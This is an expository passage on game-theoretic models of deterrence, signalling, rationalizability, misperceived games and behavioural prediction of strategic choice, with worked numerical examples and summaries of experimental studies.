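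Strategists still disagree about what conventional forces contribute. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, provided the operation can succeed within the challenger's own limits on escalation. On this view, the forces matter for what they can achieve, and the risk they create is a drawback to manage.

It is hard to estimate the risk from history. Schelling compared a government that gets through a dangerous crisis without war to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and has learned almost nothing about whether the game is safe. If each crisis had a 5% chance of leading to war, ten in a row would still end peacefully about 60% of the time.

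### Perfect deterrence theory

In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) kept Selten's test throughout but dropped the assumption that everyone always prefers backing down to fighting. They call a player's threat *credible* if the player would rather fight than concede, and *capable* if the opponent would rather keep the status quo than fight.

Their Unilateral Deterrence Game adds a move to the simple game. The challenger makes a demand or does not, the defender concedes or resists, and if she resists the challenger backs down or holds firm. Backward induction gives these results when each side knows the other's preferences:

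| Challenger's threat credible? | Defender's threat credible? | Defender's threat capable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Status quo survives |
| Yes | No | Yes | Defender concedes |
| Yes | Yes | No | They fight |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Status quo survives |

In the first row, deterrence succeeds even though the defender would never choose war. The challenger makes no demand because he expects her to resist, and she can resist safely because she expects him to back down. In the second row, the challenger would hold firm, so she concedes. An analyst who studied only the defender could not tell these two cases apart. In the third row, deterrence fails even though her threat is completely credible, because the challenger prefers war to the status quo.

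Governments rarely know each other's preferences this well. Zagare and Kilgour therefore also analyse games in which a player may be one of several types, such as a defender who would fight or one who would concede. A threat's credibility is then the probability the challenger assigns to facing a defender who would fight. In the simple two-move game this probability is *p*, and the threat still deters if *p* > *V*/(*V* + *C*). A threat can work even when everyone is rational, because some defenders would fight and the challenger cannot tell which type he faces.

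Zagare uses the theory to argue that beyond a certain point extra destructive power does not strengthen deterrence, and that it can make a promise to defend an ally harder to believe. Classical theorists generally held that deterrence is more secure when war would be more destructive. Zagare instead favours a minimum deterrent, destructive enough to hurt but not so destructive that no one would use it.

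Zagare reports considerable empirical support, most of it for general relationships. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush studied 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that imposed settlements lasted longer than negotiated ones, as they had deduced from the theory. This result supports the theory, but other theories could also explain why a defeated state stays quiet. In the most direct test, published in 2011, Quackenbush compared the equilibrium predictions with actual outcomes and found the predictions "generally supported by the empirical record". He first had to construct measures of each government's payoffs, which Zagare calls perhaps the most daunting part of testing any rational choice theory. A forecaster would have to construct such measures before the crisis is over.

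### Signalling resolve

If deterrence depends on what the challenger believes about the defender's type, defenders have reason to say they will fight whether or not they would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that in his bargaining model an announcement with no downside for the sender changes nothing, because every type would say whatever brought the smallest demand and the challenger would learn nothing. To be informative, a signal must have a downside that a less resolute government might not accept. His examples include mobilising troops, building weapons, signing alliances and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them.

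A small example shows how the size of the cost matters. Suppose 10% of defenders are resolute, meaning they lose 5 by fighting and 8 by yielding. The rest are soft, and lose 10 by fighting and 1 by yielding. The challenger gains *V* = 1 if the defender yields and loses *C* = 4 if the defender fights, so he holds back only if he thinks the chance of a fight is above 20%. Without further information he challenges, because only the resolute 10% would fight.

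Now suppose the defender can mobilise first, at a loss of 2. A resolute defender will accept that loss to avoid losing 5, but a soft one will not accept it to avoid losing 1. A challenger who treats mobilisation as proof of resolve will therefore be right, and there will be no war.

If mobilising lowers a defender's payoff by only 0.5, a soft defender is tempted to bluff. In equilibrium, soft defenders mobilise 44% of the time, so one in five mobilising defenders is resolute. This makes the challenger indifferent between challenging and not challenging, and he challenges half of those who mobilise. War breaks out in 5% of cases, compared with 10% when no one can signal. With this weaker signal, a risk of war remains even though everyone reasons perfectly and has correct beliefs about the odds.

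Fearon also argues that some of the most convincing signals are convincing because they create a real risk of war, which a resolute government fears less than an irresolute one. Signalling can therefore make war more likely, even when it is meant to prevent it.

### Why rational governments can still fight

Fearon's larger question is why rational governments ever fight, given that war is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *w* and war costs A and its opponent *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A between *w* − *a* and *w* + *b*. Such a range exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither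 side likes gambling. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find or keep a bargain, and not only that a government believed the war would be worth its cost.

One reason is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. In the $100 example, A might not know B's cost of war, which is $10 with probability 0.3 and $40 with probability 0.7. The first type of B will fight unless it keeps at least $40, while the second will settle for $10. A can demand $60, which both types accept, or $90, which only the second accepts. Demanding $90 gives A $90 with probability 0.7 and a war worth $30 with probability 0.3, an average of $72. A rational A therefore demands $90 and accepts a 30% chance of war. A cannot learn B's cost by asking, because both types would claim it is $10.

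Fearon finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also concealed how strongly he supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

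Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But if Japan had announced how good its troops were, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

A second reason is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. A rising power might promise not to exploit its future strength if its declining rival refrains from attacking now. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Better information would not prevent such a war. Fearon's third, less convincing reason is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Powell (2006) argues that this is also a commitment problem.

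Fearon's argument defends the rational actor model by showing that a ruinous war can break out even when everyone involved is rational. But it also limits how well the model can forecast war. In the $100 example, an analyst who knew everything except the cost that B is hiding could say only that war had a 30% chance. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that this problem is general. Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so even when they hold, whether war follows is partly random, and explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

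### Several forecasts from one game

Uncertainty about types also tends to create more equilibria. The example where mobilising costs 2 has a second equilibrium, in which nobody mobilises. The challenger would treat mobilisation as meaningless and challenge anyway, so even a resolute defender doesn't mobilise. He always challenges, and war follows in 10% of cases, compared with none in the equilibrium where he trusts the signal, even though the payoffs and the mix of defenders are the same. Both equilibria also pass the extension of Selten's test to games with hidden types, which requires players to update their beliefs sensibly after moves they expect but places few limits on their beliefs after moves they don't expect. Theorists have proposed further tests that would rule out the second equilibrium, on the grounds that only a resolute defender could gain by mobilising, but a real challenger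 may not reason that way.

Zagare and Kilgour's models have the same problem on a larger scale. Their game of mutual deterrence has some equilibria in which the status quo can survive, others in which someone attacks, and one that involves bluffing. According to Zagare, each of their four main games with incomplete information always has an equilibrium in which nobody challenges, but it is rarely the only one. War is usually still possible under the conditions most favourable to peace.

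Zagare uses two equilibria of one of these games, the Asymmetric Escalation Game, to explain very different crises. In both, the challenger starts a crisis expecting the defender to give in, and is surprised when the defender resists. In the first, the challenger concludes that the defender will match any further escalation, so he stops. In the second, he concludes that escalating will make the defender capitulate, and if he is wrong the result is all-out war. Zagare associates the first pattern with Cuba in 1962, where he thinks Soviet leaders had come to believe that the United States would remove the missiles by force. He associates the second with the crisis of 1914. He counts such case studies as limited evidence for the theory. They are weak tests, because an analyst who already knows how a crisis ended can choose the equilibrium that fits.

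Schram's main model, by contrast, has essentially one equilibrium, so it gives a definite prediction for any set of payoffs. This is partly because it assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, an assumption Fearon drops when he explains war by private information.

The deterrence condition holds in every equilibrium of the simple game, because it describes only the challenger's best response to his own beliefs. The value of *p* changes from one equilibrium to another. In the mobilisation example, a challenger who sees troops moving may put the chance of a fight at 100% or at 10%, depending on how he interprets the mobilisation. An analyst who knows the challenger's stakes exactly therefore still needs evidence of how he interprets the signal.

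## Why rational players may not reach an equilibrium

Players' beliefs can make a forecast wrong even in a game without signals or hidden payoffs. Ann and Bob crash when each feels sure that the other will swerve. Ann may know that Bob is rational, and that he knows the same about her, but in many games such knowledge does little to narrow down what the other player will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently studied how much players can infer from it.

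### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Bernheim assumes that the players' rationality and payoffs are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A strategy is then *rationalizable* if a player can defend it with a chain of beliefs that never treats anyone as irrational. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, define this in steps. A strategy is justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent. To be rationalizable, it must be a best response to a belief that gives weight only to the opponent's justifiable strategies, which must be justified in the same way, and so on.

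A defender has one force to protect two mountain passes. If she places it at the pass that is attacked, it destroys the attacker. If she keeps it in the centre, it can reach either pass in time to drive the attacker off, but not to destroy him. Her payoff is -1 if she guards a pass and no attack comes. The attacker's payoff is listed first.

| | Defender guards north | Defender stays in the centre | Defender guards south |
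|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker goes north** | −4, 2 | −1, 0 | 4, −4 |
| **Attacker holds back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Attacker goes south** | 4, −4 | −1, 0 | −4, 2 |

In the only equilibrium, with or without randomising, he holds back and she stays in the centre. Either side would lose by deviating alone, so an analyst would forecast peace with some confidence.

Yet all six actions are rationalizable. The attacker may go north because he expects the defender to guard the south. She would guard the south if she expected him to attack there. He would attack the south if he expected her to guard the north, and she would guard the north if she expected him to go north. This reasoning can repeat forever, with each action a best response to the belief behind it.

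He need not be certain of any of this. Suppose he thinks she has a 65% chance of staying in the centre, a 30% chance of guarding the south and a 5% chance of guarding the north. Going north is worth 0.35 to him on average and holding back is worth 0, so he attacks even though he thinks she will probably play her equilibrium strategy.

Common knowledge of rationality does eliminate some actions. Suppose the attacker could also shell an empty hill, at a loss of 1 whatever the defender did. He would always do better to hold back. A defender who knows the attacker is rational then has no reason to guard the hill, and an attacker who knows this can assume her force is elsewhere. The same kind of reasoning leaves only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the border game it rules out shelling and guarding the hill and no other actions.

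Bernheim concluded that Nash equilibrium is a hypothesis about what people expect, which may be plausible in one game and implausible in another. Players might follow convention or try to outguess each other, and he called the question "one of psychology, not rationality." In his example, the only equilibrium gives each player 3, but two players who are equally good at outguessing each other average 3.5. Aggressive players might therefore be glad to avoid the equilibrium.

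### Knowing what the enemy expects

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players' expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each knows both sides' payoffs, knows that both are rational, and knows the probabilities with which the other expects him or her to take each action. None of this has to be common knowledge, but each player must be completely certain of it.

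In the border game, suppose the attacker expects the defender to guard the south, and she knows it. She can work out that he will go north, so she will guard the north. If he knows that she expects him there, he can no longer expect her to guard the south. Players cannot keep expectations that are out of equilibrium once each knows what the other expects.

This knowledge of expectations is the hardest condition to meet between enemies. Aumann and Brandenburger themselves wonder whether anyone can know what others think. They offer the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, but add that they do not want to make too much of it. Military planners have no such access to the other side's thinking, and they work hard to hide their own. An attacker who means to go north gains by making the defender expect him in the south, so he deliberately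 breaks the condition when he deceives her. A spy in the attacker's headquarters would not restore it, because the attacker would also have to know what the defender expects, and if he learned of the spy he would change his plan.

Even when the conditions hold, the players' actions may not form an equilibrium, because the conditions only guarantee that their expectations do. For example, two drivers in Chicken can each expect the other to drive on with probability 0.1, each know the other's expectation, and still both drive on.

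Crises often involve more than two governments, and the conditions for equilibrium are much stronger with more than two players. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two people play matching pennies while a third decides whether to bet on them. He can take 2 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and he should take the 2. But he may think that the two players' choices are linked and that the coins will match three times in four, which makes the bet worth 2.25. He may bet even if all three are rational and each knows what the others expect. To rule this out, the players must start from the same probabilities, and their expectations must be common knowledge. A government that watches two rivals and wonders whether they are coordinating faces a similar problem.

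### Several equilibria and focal points

Players who all expect an equilibrium can still fail to reach one if the game has several, because each may expect a different one. In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so both may drive straight and crash.

Schelling's answer was that people look for a focal point, a solution that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. His best-known example is two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. As Bernheim retells it, natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, and both groups generally succeed. But a native and a tourist trying to meet each other may fail, even if each knows the other's habits, because each has a reason to go to the other's place. Schelling thought enemies settle the limits of a war in a similar way, and that "no nuclear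 weapons" is an easier limit to recognise than "a few". But enemies with different histories and military doctrines may, like the native and the tourist, fail to settle on the same limit.

Rational players may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one is better for everyone. Suppose two states can each arm or show restraint. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, but a state does better to show restraint only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Harsanyi and Selten proposed an extra principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all. According to *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, they accepted that this was an unsatisfactory stopgap. Talking may not help either, because each state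 gains from the other's restraint whatever it plans to do itself, so it would promise restraint in either case. Aumann argued that such a promise conveys only what a player wants the other to do.

### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Players who intend to play an equilibrium still have to find one. With two players, a crude method is to guess which actions each side uses, solve for the probabilities that make those actions equally good, and check that no other action is better. There are 49 combinations to try if each side has 3 actions, about a million if each has 10, and about 10<sup>30</sup> if each has 50.

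Better methods exist, but probably none is fast on every game. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, first presented in 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest problems in this class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games the same year. Daskalakis and his co-authors took this difficulty as a reason to doubt equilibrium as a prediction, since people are unlikely to settle on something that no feasible computation can find.

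This is a worst-case result about how computing time grows with the size of the game. The border game is still easy to solve, and typical large games may be too. Some large games have a structure that makes them easier. Linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, solves two-person zero-sum games, for example. Finding the best airport plan against a single type of attacker takes one linear program per terminal, so even the largest of the Los Angeles games needs only eight. Most models of deterrence are tiny by comparison. The objection is stronger against a forecast of a long campaign in which each side has many moves and sees little of what the other does.

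### What learning delivers

Players who cannot deduce an equilibrium might learn one. Suppose a player looks back over many rounds and calculates how much better she would have done by guarding the south every time she guarded the north. This difference is her regret, and a no-regret method reduces the average of every such regret to zero over time. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simple no-regret method, in which a player switches to another action with a probability proportional to her regret at not having used it. If everyone uses this method, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *correlated equilibria*.

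In a correlated equilibrium, players can coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose a traffic light tells either Ann or Bob to drive on, with equal probability, and tells the other to swerve. Neither gains by disobeying, they never crash, and each gets an average payoff of 0, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. For players who learn, the history of play can serve as the shared signal. But correlated equilibrium is a much looser prediction than Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, it allows any crash rate from zero to one in nineteen.

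When both players in a two-person zero-sum game use a no-regret learning method, each side's average behaviour approaches an equilibrium strategy. This is not guaranteed in other games. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell studied *uncoupled* learning, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. This is realistic for enemies, who can only guess at each other's payoffs. They proved that, within a broad class of smooth adjustment processes, no uncoupled process leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Methods that add random experiments can eventually reach equilibrium, but sometimes only after an enormous number of rounds.

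Rare crises give players few rounds in which to learn. The attacker in the border game has three actions and payoffs between −4 and 4. If he uses a standard no-regret method for 1,000 rounds, his average payoff is guaranteed to be at most about 0.19 below what the best single action would have earned. Over 10 rounds, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 1.9 per round, nearly twice what he loses by running into the central force.

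Bernheim's more basic objection is that players who know they will meet again are playing a different game. A defender may fight over something worthless to discourage later challenges. Her behaviour may stabilise without ever approaching the equilibrium of the single crisis the analyst modelled.

### Players who see different games

Experience can correct a player's mistaken belief only if the player considers the truth possible. Suppose the border also has a mountain track that the defender thinks is impassable. In the game as she sees it, she should stay in the centre and the attacker should hold back. But the attacker has found that his troops can use the track, and her central force cannot reach it in time. He gains 4 by going that way, and she does not realise anything is wrong until he arrives.

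Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* in 1977 to describe such cases. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player, with the participants, actions and preferences as that player perceives them (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025, *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*). At the first level, no player suspects that the others see the game differently. At the second level, at least one player does, such as an attacker who knows that the defender has dismissed the track. In 1979, Bennett and a colleague applied the idea to the fall of France, when the German army came through the Ardennes, which French commanders had thought unsuitable for a major attack.

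Harsanyi's games of incomplete information assume that the players agree on the list of possible games and give some probability to the real one. These games do not capture this case, because the defender gives the track no probability at all and so has nothing to revise.

Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergame theory began as a way to analyse conflicts after the event, which is much easier than forecasting them. To forecast with a hypergame, an analyst has to know what each side has overlooked, but an analyst who works for the defender has probably overlooked the same things as the defender.

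Players can also keep a wrong model after a great deal of experience. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players who learn within a model that may be false. Each player's strategy must be the best one given her beliefs, and her beliefs must be the ones her model allows that best fit the outcomes everyone's actual behaviour produces. If her model is correct and the outcomes leave only one set of beliefs that fits, this is the same as Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players keep learning in this way and their behaviour settles down, which it may never do, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

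One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performance varies at random, so a better one usually follows a bad one, and the instructor concludes that criticism works. A government could make the same mistake about retaliation. Suppose border incidents average 10 a month and vary purely by chance. The government retaliates after bad months, which average 14 incidents, and does nothing after quiet ones, which average 6. The following month averages 10 either way. If the government assumes that any change from one month to the next is due to its own policy or to noise, it will conclude that retaliation prevents four incidents and restraint adds four, and more data will make it more certain of this.

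Berk-Nash equilibrium does not cover every kind of error. Esponda and Pouzo assume that players never rule out something that then happens. The defender who rules out the mountain track violates that assumption, so their theory cannot predict what she will believe after the attack.

### An intruder in the network

The spread of NotPetya malware around the world in 2017 is a real case of defenders having the wrong model. Researchers at first took it for a version of Petya, a program that locks files for ransom, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion, but NotPetya was designed to destroy data. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* that mistaking it for Petya delayed effective responses.

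In one security game, an attacker tries to take over servers one by one, while a defender sees only the alerts from her monitoring software. At each step, she can wait or restore the servers, which interrupts service for customers. Both sides may have a wrong model of the game, even one that gives the truth zero probability. Each side repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it observes, looks a few moves ahead as if those beliefs were true, and acts. Once the network stops changing, the beliefs approach the best available fit to the observations. If behaviour settles, it settles on a form of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

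In one simulation, every attempt to take over a server succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0 to 80%, so her beliefs settled on the best fit in that range. In simulations where the defender could have had the right model, her losses were greater the further her beliefs were from the truth. A stable outcome can therefore still involve large losses for the defender.

The game is zero-sum, but hidden information makes its ordinary equilibrium very hard to compute. One standard solver failed to converge, and another method took about 80 hours to come close. The new method converged in times ranging from 7 minutes to a little over 3 hours, although Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods rest on different assumptions and are designed to find different solutions.

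They also tested the method on a working copy of a network with 64 servers and compared it with two settings of Snort, a widely used program for detecting and blocking intrusions. One Snort setting let most customers through and the other stopped most attacks. The new method did well on both counts and adapted when the pattern of alerts changed. But the attacker in this test attacked at every step regardless of what the defender did, so the result is good evidence that a defender can adapt to a changing network but much weaker evidence about how the method would perform against an enemy who also adapts.

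### Equilibrium as a check on advice

Defenders of equilibrium can accept most of this and still find the concept useful. In *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, Myerson (1999) argues that a prediction of everyone's behaviour must be an equilibrium if it assumes that everyone is rational and understands the situation. This is close to Nash's own argument, but Myerson is mainly interested in finding flaws in institutions, because a system that fails even when nobody in it makes a mistake needs reform. He does not claim that Nash equilibrium is the only sound basis for analysis.

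The same check is useful for military advice. Suppose a planner recommends guarding the south because the attacker will go there. If the attacker learned of the plan, he would go north, so the plan works only if he fails to guess it. Staying in the centre passes the check, since the attacker gains nothing by knowing about it. It also keeps the defender's payoff at 0 whatever the attacker does, which gives her a good reason to choose it even if she does not know what he expects.

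Predicting what the attacker will do takes more than showing that the equilibrium is consistent. He has not read the planner's advice, and he may expect her to guard the south. The equilibrium's consistency gives him a reason to hold back only if he already expects her to follow it.

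## How people choose in games

The standard rule is that players choose the option with the highest expected payoff, given their beliefs about what the other side will do. This rule is easier to test in a laboratory than in a crisis, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and many people can play the same game.

### Changing one payoff in matching pennies

The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* in 2001. The treasures are games in which people played much as equilibrium predicts, and the contradictions are slightly altered versions in which they did not. One treasure is a form of matching pennies. Its payoffs are in cents, with Ann's listed first.

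| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Ann plays bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

As in ordinary matching pennies, each player chooses each action half the time in equilibrium.

Goeree and Holt then raised only Ann's payoff for top and left, from 80 to 320. Bob's payoffs haven't changed, so in equilibrium Ann must still play top half the time to leave him indifferent. Bob, however, must adjust to keep Ann indifferent. If he plays left with probability *q*, top pays Ann 40 + 280*q* and bottom pays her 80 − 40*q*, which are equal when *q* = 1/8. In a third version, they cut the same payoff to 44. Bob's equilibrium probability of playing left then rises to 10/11, while Ann's probability of playing top stays at one half.

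Fifty people took part, 25 in each position, and they played each game once.

| Ann's payoff for top and left | Top, in equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, in equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The equilibrium forecast for Bob was fairly good in all three games, but the forecast for Ann was badly wrong in two of them. Its success in the first game is weak evidence for the theory, because people who tossed a coin would have produced the same result.

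Nearly every Ann played top, which was the better choice because, with 16% of Bobs playing left, top paid 85 cents on average and bottom paid 74. The four of 25 Bobs who played left made a mistake, since left paid them 42 cents on average and right would have paid 78. In equilibrium about three Bobs would have played left, and the fourth was enough to make top the better choice for Ann.

In the experiment, people tried to get their own largest payoff. This casts doubt on the forecast that an attacker strikes the richer of two targets only a third of the time, because that forecast has the same basis as the one for Ann.

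### Quantal response

If a few mistakes can overturn a forecast, it makes sense to include them in the model. Under a *quantal response* rule, players choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over all the actions *b* that the player could take. With two actions, only the difference *d* between their expected payoffs matters, and the player chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ*d*)).

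The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. If λ is zero, she chooses at random, and as λ grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With λ = 0.2 and payoffs in cents, she takes the better of two options 55% of the time if it is better by 1 cent, 73% if it is better by 5 cents and 98% if it is better by 20 cents. The value of λ depends on the unit, so 0.2 for cents becomes 20 for dollars. An analyst who applies the rule to an attacker, as the designers of the Coast Guard's patrol schedules did, has to put the attacker's payoffs on a definite scale.

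Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey based an equilibrium concept on this rule in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player responds noisily to the other's actual choice probabilities, which reflect the other's mistakes. Players' expectations are still correct, as in a Nash equilibrium, but they don't always choose their best option.

This explains the direction of the result in the game with the 320-cent payoff. Bob's mistakes make left more common than one in eight, which makes top attractive to Ann. With λ = 0.03, for example, Ann plays top 85% of the time in equilibrium and Bob plays left 30% of the time. But 85% is about the highest rate that any value of λ can produce, and 96% of the people in Ann's position played top. With only 25 people in each position, some of the gap may be due to chance.

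In games that people play many times, the quantal response equilibrium errs in the other direction. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) re-examined experiments by Jack Ochs in which groups of sixteen people played similar games for 56 to 64 rounds. People chose the action with the large payoff more often as that payoff grew, which a Nash equilibrium rules out, but the effect was smaller than the model predicted.

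They attribute this to risk aversion, which makes the value of a payoff grow more slowly than its size. They assumed that a sum *x* is worth *x*<sup>1 − *r*</sup> to a player and estimated *r* at between 0.42 and 0.44 in three separate sets of experiments. With *r* in that range, four times as much money is worth only about 2.2 times as much to the player.

Goeree and colleagues also designed a game to separate risk aversion from noise. Each player had a safe action that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. The researchers proved that if players care only about average earnings, one of the two players must choose the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium, however noisy the choices. In the experiment, players in that role chose it only 35% of the time, and the safe action was more common in all six groups.

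The finding also means that the cents in the table were not the players' true payoffs. An analyst can get the payoffs wrong even in a laboratory, where the experimenter hands out the money. The parameter *r* may also measure more than risk aversion. Ochs had paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, which should in theory remove the effect of risk aversion, yet the estimate for his experiments was just as high. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed, but people may instead pay less attention to the difference between two large numbers than between two small ones, whatever the numbers stand for.

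### Thinking a few steps ahead

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but still anticipate each other correctly. *Level-k* models drop the assumption of correct anticipation. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other side, usually at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on.

In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose left or right with equal probability, so top is worth an average of 180 cents to her and bottom 60. A level-2 Bob expects her to play top, so he plays right. Most people did roughly this. A level-3 Ann would expect Bob to play right and switch to bottom, but only one of the 25 Anns played bottom.

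The best-known test of these models is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7, because the target cannot be higher than that. If everyone sees this, guesses above 44.4 are pointless too, and the argument continues down to 0, the only equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore enough to determine the answer in this game, whereas it ruled out almost nothing in the border game.

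In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this version with four groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13 a round. Nobody guessed 0 in the first round. The average guess was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5, and anyone who had played the equilibrium would have lost. Almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or 2, and at most a tenth corresponded to level 3 or above.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) is a variation in which players expect their opponents to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. Its only parameter is the average level in the population, which they suggested setting at 1.5. The table shows each model's predictions for the guessing game.

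| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k model, guesses approach 0 as players' level of reasoning rises, but in the cognitive hierarchy model they stop falling before they reach 0, because even a sophisticated player allows for the people who guess at random. The cognitive hierarchy model's guesses are better for someone who wants to win.

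A player who guesses 33 may be unable to think further, or may think that other people won't. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised a game in which each further step is easy. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the natural starting point, and the best reply to any request above 11 is to undercut it by one. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Arad and Rubinstein found that a mixture of players at levels 0 to 3 and some who chose at random best explained play in three versions of the game. Since undercutting by one takes almost no arithmetic, difficulty with arithmetic cannot be the main reason people stop after a few steps.

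### Which model predicts best

Any of these models can do well in a game that suits it, so a more demanding test is to estimate a model's parameters on some games and predict choices in others. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) did this in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, using 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest.

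In 82% of the games, at least one person took an action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so under the theory alone the data would be impossible. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a fixed chance that a player ignores the equilibrium and chooses at random. The best-fitting chance was well over half. Even with this adjustment, and with the equilibrium chosen afterwards to match the results best, which no forecaster could do, Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour significantly worse than the best behavioural model on most of the datasets.

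Models based on noisy choice predicted better in five datasets, and models based on a few steps of thinking predicted better in five others, including the pooled one, so neither explanation was clearly better. The best of the established models, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, combines noisy choice with limited reasoning.

This model has five parameters, and critics can reasonably object that a sufficiently flexible theory can fit anything. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in a single game if the analyst can choose any distribution for the errors. The usual formula with a single λ is more restrictive, as the 85% ceiling in the matching pennies game shows. Overfitting is also a danger in practice. One variant that Wright and Leyton-Brown tried ranked fifth on the data used to fit it but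 fourteenth on new games.

However, flexibility does not explain the main result. A simpler model, a cognitive hierarchy with noisy choice, predicted play in new games better than Stahl and Wilson's model with only two parameters, λ and the average level. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend starting from λ = 0.20, with payoffs in cents, and an average level of 1.12. These values put about a third of people at level 0, far more than most researchers assume. This could mean the model is missing something about how people think, but Wright and Leyton-Brown take seriously the possibility that many people do not reason about their opponent in such games.

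*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports these findings but qualifies them. The researchers collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions for each player. Every game had at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises, so the study does not cover games like matching pennies. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action and used it as the benchmark. A model's *completeness* is its accuracy on a scale where random guessing is 0% and the network's accuracy is 100%.

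| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noisy choice | 77.5% |
| Level 1 with noisy choice and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with noisy choice, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
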